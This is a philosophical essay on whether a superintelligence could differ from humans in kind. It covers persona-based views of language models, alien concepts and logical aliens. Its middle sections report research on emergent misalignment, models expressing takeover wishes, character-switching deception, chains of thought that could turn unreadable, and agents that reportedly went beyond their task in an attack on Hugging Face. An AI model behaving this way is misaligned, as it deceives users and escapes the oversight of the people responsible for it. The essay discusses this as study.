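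Patel tested this claim with two examples. He said that between 21 and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which means they can't do tasks like totaling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that a group that large can't all have defective brains. He said they lack software, much as an English speaker may lack Mandarin, and could acquire it if they wanted it enough. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that such differences are partly innate. Deutsch suggested that adults might be responding to some trait of the children that no researcher has measured. This reply is weak because he couldn't say what the trait was, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Innate differences in speed and memory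 could also explain the twins' scores, and the universality argument allows for those.

Patel's other example was a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. If the cat has a limited form of creativity, ours might be limited as well. Deutsch attributed the cat's success to a very sophisticated inherited program, and said that no animal can tell a story or form an explanation. He may be right about cats, but even if people have an ability that cats lack, that ability could still have limits.

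Patel also asked what could prove Deutsch wrong. Deutsch said that no experiment could, since his view is a philosophical theory, and that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why, as mathematicians have done by proving that no method can solve certain problems. Without an explanation, he said, "we might be limited" is no better than the suggestion that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier. This is a fair complaint about Rees, who gives no example of a concept beyond our reach. But people who were unable to form a concept, a condition philosophers call cognitive closure, would also be unable to describe it, so we would expect a lack of examples whether or not the condition affects us.

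### Thirty-two million years with a pencil

Working at one operation a second without breaks, the clerk would need about 32 million years to reproduce one page of a language model's reasoning. This assumes that the model has a trillion weights and uses each of them once, in one multiplication and one addition, for every piece of a word it writes. Each piece then takes about two trillion operations, and a page of 500 pieces, or slightly less than 400 words, takes 10^15. In a lifetime of eighty years, the clerk would complete about 2.5 billion operations, roughly one eight-hundredth of the work for the first piece. The weights alone, at 500 to a page, would fill two billion pages.

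Deutsch accepts that time and memory limit what people can do. He told Patel that nobody could have every possible conversation, and that finding the shortest route through a large number of cities can take longer than the age of the universe. But he distinguishes these resource limits, which affect every physical mind, from limits on the kinds of computation a mind can perform. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argued, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. A clerk a million times faster would finish the page in about 32 years, and one 10^15 times faster would need a second. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. If Patel is right, Deutsch's reply applies to people who might someday be enhanced and has little bearing on people as they are now.

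More time would not necessarily bring understanding either. In the "Chinese room", a thought experiment described by Searle (2002), a man follows a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of it. In a simpler case, a clerk who adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, at one addition a second, takes more than eleven days and ends up knowing the total but not why it is right. Pairing 1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 999,999 and so on gives 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001. This takes a minute and explains the answer. Understanding a long computation often means finding a shortcut like this one.

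A difference of 10^15 steps is still a difference in quantity when we ask what a person could compute in principle. But for someone who has to check a machine's work within a human lifetime, it amounts to a difference in kind unless the work has a summary short enough to grasp. Human experts can usually provide such a summary, but neither Aaronson's argument nor Deutsch's shows that every useful computation has one. If a superintelligence relied on computations without such summaries, people could follow any single step and still not understand the whole.

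### Characters drawn from human writing

The argument from origin concerns the language models that companies are building, which may pick up human ways of thinking from human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of whom work at Anthropic, give the most developed version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*.

The persona selection model starts with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict text. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To predict how the story continues, it helps to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. A network that trains on enough such text learns to simulate a huge variety of characters, or personas. In post-training, developers reward good answers in conversations between a user and an assistant. According to the persona selection model, this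 stage mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The user is then talking to a character that the network simulates, much as an author writes a character in a story.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had surprisingly broad effects. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, which had no obvious connection with the code. But a person who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but it implied different things about its author's character.

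Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that controlled this kind of malice. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how badly the model behaved, and the same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. The Assistant also sometimes talks as if it were human. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

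These findings are stronger evidence for human-like goals and concepts than for human-like procedures. Marks and colleagues say their model predicts human-like intentions, but the underlying network's abilities limit how well it carries them out. They use this distinction to explain errors that few people would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A network could use internal steps that no person takes to produce a character who reasons like a person, just as a novelist can write convincing dialogue for a detective without solving crimes as a detective would.

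Outsiders are also limited in what they can check. Marks and colleagues argue that nothing they know of in Claude's post-training would directly encourage its displays of emotion, but the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature. The search for familiar patterns may also be biased, because most methods for looking inside a model begin with a concept that people already have, as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). Such methods are good at finding human concepts but little else. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own evidence.

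### The shoggoth behind the mask

A rival view is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the network has its own goals, which may be inscrutable to us, and it plays the friendly Assistant only because that serves those goals. Understanding the Assistant's character therefore wouldn't tell us what the system would do in an extreme situation. On the opposite view, which Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the network is a simulator with no goals, and everything the system seems to want belongs to the character.

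Between these extremes, the network might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when asked about the Olympics. Bob would be truthful in saying he doesn't know, so the system as a whole would deceive its users without either character lying.

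When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated them as part of a computer file and continued the file. If the network had strong goals of its own, one might expect to see signs of them when it isn't playing the Assistant, but in most cases the researchers found none.

The other observation is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide the task: heads for a probability question, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails for a harmful request, which it dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, so the network had to complete the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, it favored the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, whereas the same network before post-training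 usually gave both outcomes about equal chances. Post-training had evidently changed more than what the Assistant says. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network has acquired preferences, and supporters of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations show which view is right.

The best evidence that something like a shoggoth is possible comes from games. Networks with random starting weights have reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing any human games. They pursue a goal very effectively, and they can't have borrowed this ability from a human character because they never learned from human text.

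A superintelligence might also come to think as we do without learning from human text. Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that human experts' ways of representing a problem are in a sense optimal. An experienced firefighter recognizes a typical garage fire immediately and knows which few signs to watch. Machine learning is also meant to keep the useful cues and ignore the rest, so a machine that learned the same job might end up with similar representations. But the best representation depends on the thinker's limits. A firefighter relies on a few signs partly because nobody can attend to hundreds at once, and a machine that could would have no reason to stop at a few.

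### What more reinforcement learning might change

Developers are using more and more reinforcement learning in post-training, which could weaken the argument from origin. How much depends partly on whether post-training teaches new abilities or draws out ones the network already has. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

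Even when a network has to learn something new, it may build on the characters it can already simulate. Marks and colleagues compare this with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Reuse is easy as long as developers reward behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. It would be harder if they trained a system to read genomic data directly or to run hundreds of factories at once, because no character in human writing has done these things.

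Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but the three researchers did not notice their model becoming worse at predicting how AI assistants behave. This is an informal impression, and they think the model could plausibly become much less useful. Newer systems also train on text about earlier AI assistants, which might make the Assistant a more stable character but not a more human one. It is unclear whether chains of thought will stay readable. If the network treats them as the Assistant's thoughts, they should keep looking like human thoughts, but if it treats them as scratch work for getting the right answer, reinforcement learning could turn them into a private shorthand.

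A superintelligence would also have to surpass the people whose writing it learned from. It could do this by running a human-like character very fast, as with the emulated mathematician, or by combining knowledge that no single person has. If reinforcement learning produces abilities that neither speed nor knowledge can explain, the system will not have learned them by imitating people, so their origin will be no reason to expect it to think as humans do.

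## The case that a superintelligence could differ from us in kind

A machine would be what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence if training gave it an ability that neither speed nor borrowed knowledge could explain. He thinks this is possible mainly because evolution seems to have made such a jump already, between other apes and us.

### The jump from apes to people

Other animals have no language with a grammar, make only simple tools and plan very little. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that much of this difference comes from particular features of how human brains are organized. Processing power alone is unlikely to explain it, because elephants and whales have bigger brains than we do. Large societies don't explain it either, since ants have those, while small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have most of the abilities that distinguish humans. Chimpanzees don't acquire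 these abilities even after years of training. The changes that produced the human brain were small and recent on an evolutionary scale, so further changes might produce abilities that we lack and can't list.

He also argues from people with specific deficits. Some people of normal intelligence can't recognize faces, and others can't make sense of music. These abilities evidently need specialized circuits as well as general intelligence, so there may be useful circuits that no human has. However, many people who can't recognize faces identify their friends by voice, hair or walk, so lacking the circuit makes the task harder but not impossible.

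The comparison of brain sizes is only partly sound. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2014 that nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Whales are a better example, since a pilot whale's cortex appears to have more than twice as many neurons as ours.

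A more serious difficulty is that people differ from apes in culture as well as in their brains. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without algebra, so a human brain alone is not enough to produce it. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better on tests of learning from others and working out what others intended. This suggests that young children's advantage over chimpanzees lies mainly in picking up what other people know.

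Bostrom can answer that learning from others also depends on the brain, since chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned to talk. But the rival explanation still affects what we can infer from the jump. If the crucial change gave our ancestors language, and language can express any thought, they crossed a threshold that a species crosses only once, as Deutsch believes, and there need not be another above us. If the change instead added one of many possible useful abilities, a superintelligence could have many that we lack. A single jump is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

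### The space of possible minds

Another argument starts from the variety of minds that could exist. In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a survey of the "space of possible minds", which he thought had many gaps and no single line between things with minds and things without them. *The Universe of Minds* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes this space as a huge map where all humans fit in a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and the rest is for other minds.

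In 2008, Yudkowsky warned against generalizing about minds because so many different minds are possible. Even if we count only those that a trillion bits can describe, there could be up to 2 to the power of a trillion of them. Any one of these could disprove a claim that all minds have some feature, or prove a claim that at least one does.

Roman Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* treats every mind as a program and offers a proof that there are infinitely many. The proof starts with a mind whose favorite number is N, copies it with the favorite number changed to N + 1, and repeats this forever. Another infinite series comes from making each mind pause slightly longer between steps. But if the first mind reasons like a person, so do all the others, and the proof therefore shows no variety in how minds reason. Having infinitely many minds also makes it hard to say what a "tiny part" of the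 map is. About 100 billion people have ever lived, but there are infinitely many possible minds that think like people, and their share of all possible minds depends on how much weight each mind gets.

Yampolskiy also argues that some minds must be beyond full human understanding, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some minds have far more. The argument works only if understanding another mind requires a separate state for each of its states. We don't usually require that much for understanding. For example, a child who has learned to carry the tens understands how to do every sum, even though there are infinitely many.

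Even so, the map makes it plausible that minds very unlike ours could exist. To predict whether anyone will build one, we also need to know which minds the builders' methods tend to produce. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books aren't, because writers don't choose letters at random. Suppose only one possible mind in a billion reasons like a person. If training is equally likely to produce any possible mind, the odds are about a billion to one against a humanlike result. If each humanlike mind is a trillion times more likely to come out of training than each of the others, the odds are about a thousand to one in favor. We can't tell from the map which of these is closer to the truth.

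Neural networks don't sample all possible rules equally. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis chose random weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2^128 possible rules for assigning a yes or no to every combination of such inputs, but simple rules came up far more often than they would have if all were equally likely. But a simple procedure need not be one that humans use. For example, a chess program that tries every move is simple to describe, but people don't play that way.

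Training further narrows the range of possible reasoning procedures, but it scores outputs, so it can't distinguish two procedures that always give the same answers. For comparison, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes, with a lens that focuses light on a retina, because optics allows few good designs. But the nerve fibers in our eyes run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit, while those in an octopus's eyes run behind it and leave none. A machine's reasoning might likewise resemble ours where the problem allows only a few solutions and differ elsewhere.

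### A different process of origin

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki argues from how AI comes about and makes no claim about the whole range of possible minds. He says the intelligence this process produces is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". An AI system can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them. As it overtakes people in more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is.

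His main concern is generalization, which is how a system extends what it has learned to situations its training didn't cover. He writes that we can't assume machine intelligence follows human principles by default, or generalizes from them as a person would, because it comes from a fundamentally different process than ours. One of his examples is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against tricking people, but they took other actions that went beyond their task and against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. Most people who understood why tricking the staff was wrong would see that the other actions were wrong too, although some people also keep one moral rule while breaking others.

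Pachocki also has doubts about relying on what models learn from human text. Developers can steer a model towards the well-behaved characters in its training data, but enough training on very difficult objectives can teach it to bend its well-meaning thoughts to fit the goal. People rationalize in the same way, so this example shows a problem with the model's values more than an inhuman way of thinking.

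Despite the essay's title, Pachocki claims that AI has a different origin and a different profile of abilities, not that it follows different laws of logic. He accepts that models work through abstract concepts and can simulate some aspects of human behavior. He also says nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization. Without one, a different origin is a good reason not to assume that a machine will think like us, but it isn't enough to predict that the machine will think differently.

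### Thoughts that we might be unable to have

A superintelligence might also have concepts that we can't form. The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this limit in 1989. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. A monkey is closed to the idea of an electron and we aren't, though electrons are just as real for the monkey. A machine could therefore grasp something that is closed to us.

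McGinn (1993) used this idea to explain why philosophical disagreements are so hard to resolve. His hypothesis was that human minds aren't suited to answering certain philosophical questions, even though the questions have answers. He thought the hypothesis couldn't be proved in the usual way, so he claimed only that it may be true and asked readers for "mere respect" for it.

Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). If a creature's inborn structure limits which concepts it can have, there will be thoughts it can't think. We also have an inborn structure, so it would be surprising if no thought were beyond us. But a fixed structure doesn't have to impose such a limit, and Deutsch holds that ours doesn't because people are universal explainers.

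The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick reply that these arguments are mostly about what an unaided brain can do, whereas scientists also rely on instruments, notation, computers and colleagues. No one can picture curved four-dimensional spacetime, but physicists can describe it in equations, calculate with them and check the results. Boudry and Vlerick therefore distinguish representing something accurately from grasping it intuitively. A failure of intuition doesn't show that people can't represent something with the help of tools.

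This is a good answer to the comparison with monkeys, which can't write anything down. It applies less clearly when tools carry out most of the reasoning, as they do for a clerk who follows a long computation without understanding it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied because the proof convinced them that the theorem was true without giving them much idea why.

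### Davidson's objection and Nagel's reply

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of wholly alien concepts makes sense. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories that organizes experience, so people with different schemes would have thoughts with no counterpart in each other's minds. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson pointed out that the usual examples undermine themselves. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, thought that the worldview in Hopi, a Native American language, was too alien to be matched with English, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

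Davidson assumed that people share a conceptual scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. A completely different scheme would then belong to a language that we couldn't translate to any significant extent. We would still need a way to tell that it was a language, and one proposal is that its sentences fit the facts, meaning that most of them are true. The test for an alien scheme would then be whether its language is "largely true but not translatable".

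Davidson argued that we cannot understand truth in a language independently of translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski's condition that any theory of truth for a language must produce, for each sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true in German if and only if snow is white". The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence into English, so we could not complete such a statement for a sentence that we could not translate.

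Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that he can translate Plutonian, which we can't. Davidson argued that this wouldn't establish that Plutonian is a language beyond our translation, because we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. The same doubt would apply to a machine that claimed to be translating thoughts beyond our comprehension.

Davidson accepted that translation can fail in smaller ways. One language can have a word that matches nothing in another, and we can recognize the gap because most of what surrounds it does translate. To interpret people at all, we have to assume that they are right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, he probably uses the word differently from us rather than being mistaken about the boat. In harder cases, nothing forces us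 to decide whether someone has different concepts or just different beliefs. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. He also thought the claim that everyone shares one conceptual scheme made no more sense than the claim that schemes differ.

Davidson mentions in a parenthesis that he is ignoring cases where translation works better in one direction than the other. A superintelligence could be such a case, because it might be able to put everything we say into its own terms while we could translate only part of what it says.

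Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's position makes reality depend on what people are able to think. He considered people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. Many mathematical truths that the rest of us can understand are permanently beyond them. If one of these people suspected that there were such truths, he would be right, even though he couldn't give an example. Nagel then supposed that other beings might be as far above us as we are above these people. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) examines this argument.

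Edward thinks this explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp, but he points out that Nagel never answers Davidson's argument from Tarski. Edward instead imagines a child who knows the rules of chess, sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow, and tests show that the child never will, except in simple positions. Yet the child has every concept the explanation uses, such as kings and moves. In the same way, superior beings might make true statements that translate perfectly into English but that no human could ever understand. So there could be truths beyond us even if Davidson is right about translation.

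On this account, a superintelligence could be incomprehensible without having any alien concepts. In Edward's story, the chessboard already keeps track of the position, but this doesn't help the child. That is a problem for supporters of the speed view, who might say that the child lacks only memory, which paper and computers supply. The story leaves open the factual question of whether any adult is permanently in the child's situation.

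### Whether Davidson's test fits AI

Davidson was thinking of speakers with beliefs and desires, and an AI system might have neither. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that an AI's outputs could have "alien content", meanings that our languages can't express. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and identifies a crucial factor that is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unknown disease, or it might not fit any category we have.

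Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why Davidson's method might fail here. We could recognize that a system is intelligently sorting things into groups, yet find that none of our categories matches those groups. The method also relies on a speaker's beliefs, desires and rational actions, which the system might not have.

The first reason threatens Davidson's argument less than it seems to. We know the system is picking out a category of things, and we know about the patients and the birds, so this is the kind of local gap he accepted. Models that learn from human text share even more background with us. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses Davidson's argument in this way against the theorist Beatrice Fazi's claim that language models create self-enclosed "worlds" of their own. Experiments are needed to determine whether current models have xeno-representations, which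 are representations of distinctions for which we have no concept.

The second reason is more fundamental, but Davidson could reply that something without beliefs or desires isn't a speaker and therefore has no conceptual scheme. Cappelen and Dever accept that not everything has content. If somebody claims that a pet rock means "it's snowing" because of where its quartz crystals are, Cappelen and Dever expect an explanation of how crystals could give it that meaning. Their main AI example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that continued whatever text it was given. The systems that Pachocki describes operate computers and carry out research projects, so they have more behavior to interpret than GPT-3 did, whether or not they have desires in the human sense.

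Cappelen and Dever think we could find ways to communicate with an AI even if it has alien content. One way is to look for a thought of ours that plays a similar role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but a listener who treats one as the other can still communicate well enough. Another way is to adopt the machine's concept. We could define "gloobish" as whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes, but this would give us a word without any understanding. To acquire the concept, we would have to stand in the right relation to the machine's way of giving its words meaning, which might be impossible.

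Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* distinguishes strange words from a strange structure. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. "Grue" is a strange word, but it still describes objects, as "green" does. A structurally alien language might have no names or descriptions at all, and combine its basic parts in some other way. But a sentence can look structurally alien and still have ordinary content. "Socrates Plato" isn't an English sentence, but in a language where putting two names side by side means that they name the same thing, it would mean that Socrates is Plato.

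Eklund thinks that AI can learn human languages with the structure they have. But if an AI processed language differently from us and developed a language of its own, we would have no reason to assume that this language had the same structure. In the most extreme case, it would have no sentences that are true or false. Modus ponens would then have nothing to apply to, so the difference would affect logic as well as concepts. Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing. He doesn't claim that any AI uses one.

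## Whether any mind could think by other laws of logic

A logical alien is a being that thinks by laws of logic that contradict ours, such as the imagined chess player who rejects modus ponens. A mind with concepts that we lack need not be one, since it could still draw conclusions exactly as we do. *Logical aliens and where to find them* (Maksudova-Eliseeva, 2020) credits the philosopher James Conant with the term. The idea comes from Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician who did most to create modern logic.

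### Frege's madmen

Frege introduced these beings in 1893, in *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, to attack psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how human minds work. On that view, beings with different minds could have different laws of logic. Frege asked his readers to imagine that someone discovers beings who reject the law of identity, which states that every object is identical with itself.

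A supporter of psychologism can only record that one set of laws holds for us and another for the beings. Frege thought this left out the obvious question of who is right. Something can be true even if everybody takes it to be false, so a law about what people accept differs from a law about what is true. "Every object is identical with itself" mentions no people and no date. Psychologism replaces it with something like "people in 1893 can't regard an object as different from itself", which could stop being true in 1894. Anyone who asks whether we or the beings are right already assumes that some laws hold regardless of who is thinking. Frege answered that the beings would be wrong and would show "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

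He also claimed that logic prescribes how anyone ought to think. He believed every law describing how things are does this to some extent. Planets move in ellipses, for example, so anyone who wants true beliefs about planets ought to believe this. The laws of logic differ because they apply to every subject.

Both claims seem to allow that the beings think, though very badly. But Frege also mentioned a stronger view, that anyone who discards a law like identity will end up unable to judge anything. He said he would neither dispute nor endorse it. His readers still disagree about what he believed. Dirk Greimann argued in 2014 that Frege's madmen do think, though irrationally, while others hold that for Frege a being that broke the basic laws would not be thinking.

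The stronger view is more plausible if it allows for logical mistakes, treating the laws of logic like the rules of chess. Someone who puts a knight on the wrong square by accident is still playing chess and will take the move back when an opponent points it out. Someone who puts pieces wherever he likes and sees nothing to correct isn't playing chess at all. Similarly, people who make mistakes in logic are still thinking, because they recognize their mistakes. A logical alien would see nothing to correct, so on this view it wouldn't be thinking.

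### What it would take to disagree about logic

Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, finds a dilemma in Frege's argument. If we report that the beings' judgments conflict with ours, we mean that the two can't both be true. That is a logical relation, so we have already applied our logic to the beings, and they must share enough of it to contradict us. If we report only that they make different noises from us, we haven't found a disagreement, and we have no reason to call what they do thinking.

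La Vie des idées (2021) cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's story of an imaginary tribe that prices wood only by how much ground the pile covers, regardless of its height. We might try to correct them by taking a tall, cheap pile and spreading the logs out. They might reply that there is now a lot of wood and that it costs more. Wittgenstein thought we would then have to say that they mean something different by "a lot of wood" and have a different system of payment.

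We would probably treat a machine the same way. If it kept asserting "P" and "if P then Q" while denying "Q", but designed bridges that stood up, we would have good reason to think we had misread its "if". If its bridges fell down, we would call it broken. We would not conclude in either case that it had reasoned successfully by a law that contradicts modus ponens.

Like Davidson's argument about concepts, this one is about what we could recognize. Someone could reply that a mind might break our laws of logic and still think, even though we could never recognize that it was thinking.

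### From Descartes to Wittgenstein

Descartes held much the same view about God. Medieval theologians had asked whether an all-powerful God could make a contradiction true. Thomas Aquinas answered that God can do everything possible, and that contradictions aren't possible, so being unable to make one true is no lack of power. Descartes thought this still put a limit on God. He held that God could have made contradictions true, or made it false that twice four is eight, but gave us minds that can't conceive of either. Descartes wrote that we can know God had this power without grasping what it would be like, just as we can touch a mountain but can't put our arms around it.

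Conant remarks that some modern philosophers have given future science the role Descartes gave God. They consider it arrogant to assume that no later theory will overturn our logic. People who suggest that a superintelligence might reason by laws we can't conceive of give a machine the same role. The problem for both groups is that they have to describe a possibility while insisting that nobody can understand the description.

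Leibniz objected that Descartes had made God less free. If God chose the laws of logic, he had no laws to reason by when he chose them, and so could have had no reason for his choice. Kant extended the point to every thinker, arguing that the rules of logic are the rules of thought as such, whether human or divine. He concluded that we can't learn logic by studying how people actually think, because that shows only how they happen to think.

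Frege inherited this view but also treated logic as a science, with laws that are true of everything. Conant thinks the two ideas conflict. For Frege, we first grasp a thought by understanding what would make it true or false, and only then judge which it is. This account works for "it is raining". But if a being that denies the law of identity isn't thinking, the denial isn't a thought anyone could grasp and reject, and it is unclear what we are doing when we judge the law to be true. In the *Tractatus* (1921), Wittgenstein concluded that the propositions of logic say nothing; "it is raining or it isn't", for example, gives no information about the weather.

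The same difficulty affects the verdict on logical aliens. "Illogical thought is impossible" seems to state a discovery about which beings can exist. To discover this, we would have to understand what illogical thought would be and then rule it out, but we have just argued that there is nothing to understand. Many readers of the *Tractatus* believe Wittgenstein meant that there is a deep truth here that nobody can put into words. Conant rejects this because it brings back Descartes's mountain, a thought that we can touch but not hold. He compares working through the argument to peeling an onion in the expectation of finding a stone at its center. At the end, we discover only that we never had a definite question.

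### Putnam's changes of mind

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam held three different views on whether anyone could ever have reason to give up a law of logic. At first he thought this was possible, and he argued by analogy with geometry. People once considered it inconceivable that a traveler who keeps going in a straight line could return to the starting point, yet this can happen in the curved space of modern cosmology. Since something that seemed so obvious could turn out to be false, Putnam saw no reason to think the laws of logic were immune to revision.

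He later decided that at least one principle was safe, namely that not every statement is both true and false. A rational argument against it would have to rely on it, since someone who accepts every statement can't offer anything as a reason against any of them.

In his 1994 essay *Rethinking Mathematical Necessity*, Putnam withdrew this claim too, though he did not return to the first view. He concluded, in a passage Charles Travis quotes in *How Logic Speaks*, that we have not yet succeeded in giving a sense to the question whether the laws of classical logic are revisable, so we can't answer yes or no. He wrote that logical truths do not have negations "that we (presently) understand", which allows that we might come to understand them. Something similar happened in geometry. Before the nineteenth century nobody could have explained how a straight path might lead back to its start, and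 then mathematicians developed a geometry that explained it. A new logic would have to make the negations of logical truths intelligible to us in the same way before we could say that any mind reasons by it.

### What the critics say

Conant's paper reappeared in 2020 in *The Logical Alien*, a book that includes eight replies by other philosophers and Conant's answers. Several of the disputes are about the history of philosophy. A. W. Moore doubts that Descartes held the view Conant attributes to him. Sullivan (2020), in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, criticizes Conant's account of how Frege understood the necessity of logic, and Travis, in *Where Words Fail*, argues that the young Wittgenstein's criticism of Frege missed its target. If these critics are right, Conant attributed the views to the wrong people, but the dilemma about disagreement remains.

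In a review of *The Logical Alien*, Nicola Spinelli challenges a premise of Conant's argument, that we can't grasp a thought unless we can grasp what the world would be like if it were true. Spinelli uses the philosopher Edmund Husserl's distinction between meaningless strings of words, such as "but or home", and meaningful phrases that describe something impossible, such as "round square". Because we understand "round square", we can see that nothing could be one. We might understand "logically alien thought" in the same way and conclude that it is impossible.

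Mathematical practice supports Spinelli. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician assumes that there is one and derives a contradiction, which would be difficult if the assumption meant nothing. Conant could reply that the mathematician uses ordinary logic to derive the contradiction, and that if we assume the laws of logic themselves fail, we have nothing left to derive consequences with. This reply works if all the laws fail together, but not if a being rejects one law and keeps the rest.

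Özbe's *Logical Aliens?* (2022) defends Frege's simpler view that the basic laws of logic hold independently of us, so any beings whose thinking contradicted them would be wrong. Özbe adds that calling logic a condition of thought doesn't explain where its authority comes from. Someone could agree that thought requires logic and still believe that the laws of logic depend on natural facts about thinkers. Özbe attributes this position to the later Wittgenstein and argues that it leads to a self-undermining relativism.

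These philosophers disagree about whether the logical alien is mistaken, is not thinking, or is a confused idea of ours. None of these views gives a reason to expect a superintelligence that reasons well by laws that contradict all of ours.

Wannberg, reviewing the same book, has a different complaint, that nobody in it tests the argument on real cases, such as scientific revolutions or the speech of psychiatric patients with delusions. In his later replies, Conant treats truly alien thinkers as inventions of philosophers, so he might not expect such cases to settle anything. But there are also real cases within logic, where logicians have built systems that reject particular classical laws.

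### Quine's slogan

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) that anyone who claims to reject a law of logic has only changed the subject. In his view, someone who accepts some statements together with their negations no longer uses "not" for what we call negation. They have given the word a new meaning, so they haven't contradicted anybody. Quine still thought new logics could be worthwhile. He had argued in 1951 that people could revise even logic if it simplified science enough, but they would then be replacing old notions with new ones.

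Three of the best-known rival systems are intuitionistic, paraconsistent and quantum logic.

**Intuitionistic logic** comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that a mathematical statement is true only if someone can prove it by a construction. On this view, asserting "not P" means having a method that would turn any proof of P into a contradiction. Let P be the statement that a hundred sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of pi, and suppose a mathematician derives a contradiction from the assumption that they don't. This proves "not not P". A classical mathematician would then conclude that P is true, but an intuitionist wouldn't, because nobody has found the sevens or shown how far we would have to look for them.

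**Paraconsistent logic** rejects the classical rule that everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a hospital's records contain the first two lines below.

1. The patient is allergic to penicillin.
2. The patient is not allergic to penicillin.
3. So the patient is allergic to penicillin or Paris is in Peru. (This follows from line 1, since "A or B" is true whenever A is.)
4. So Paris is in Peru. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out the first half of line 3.)

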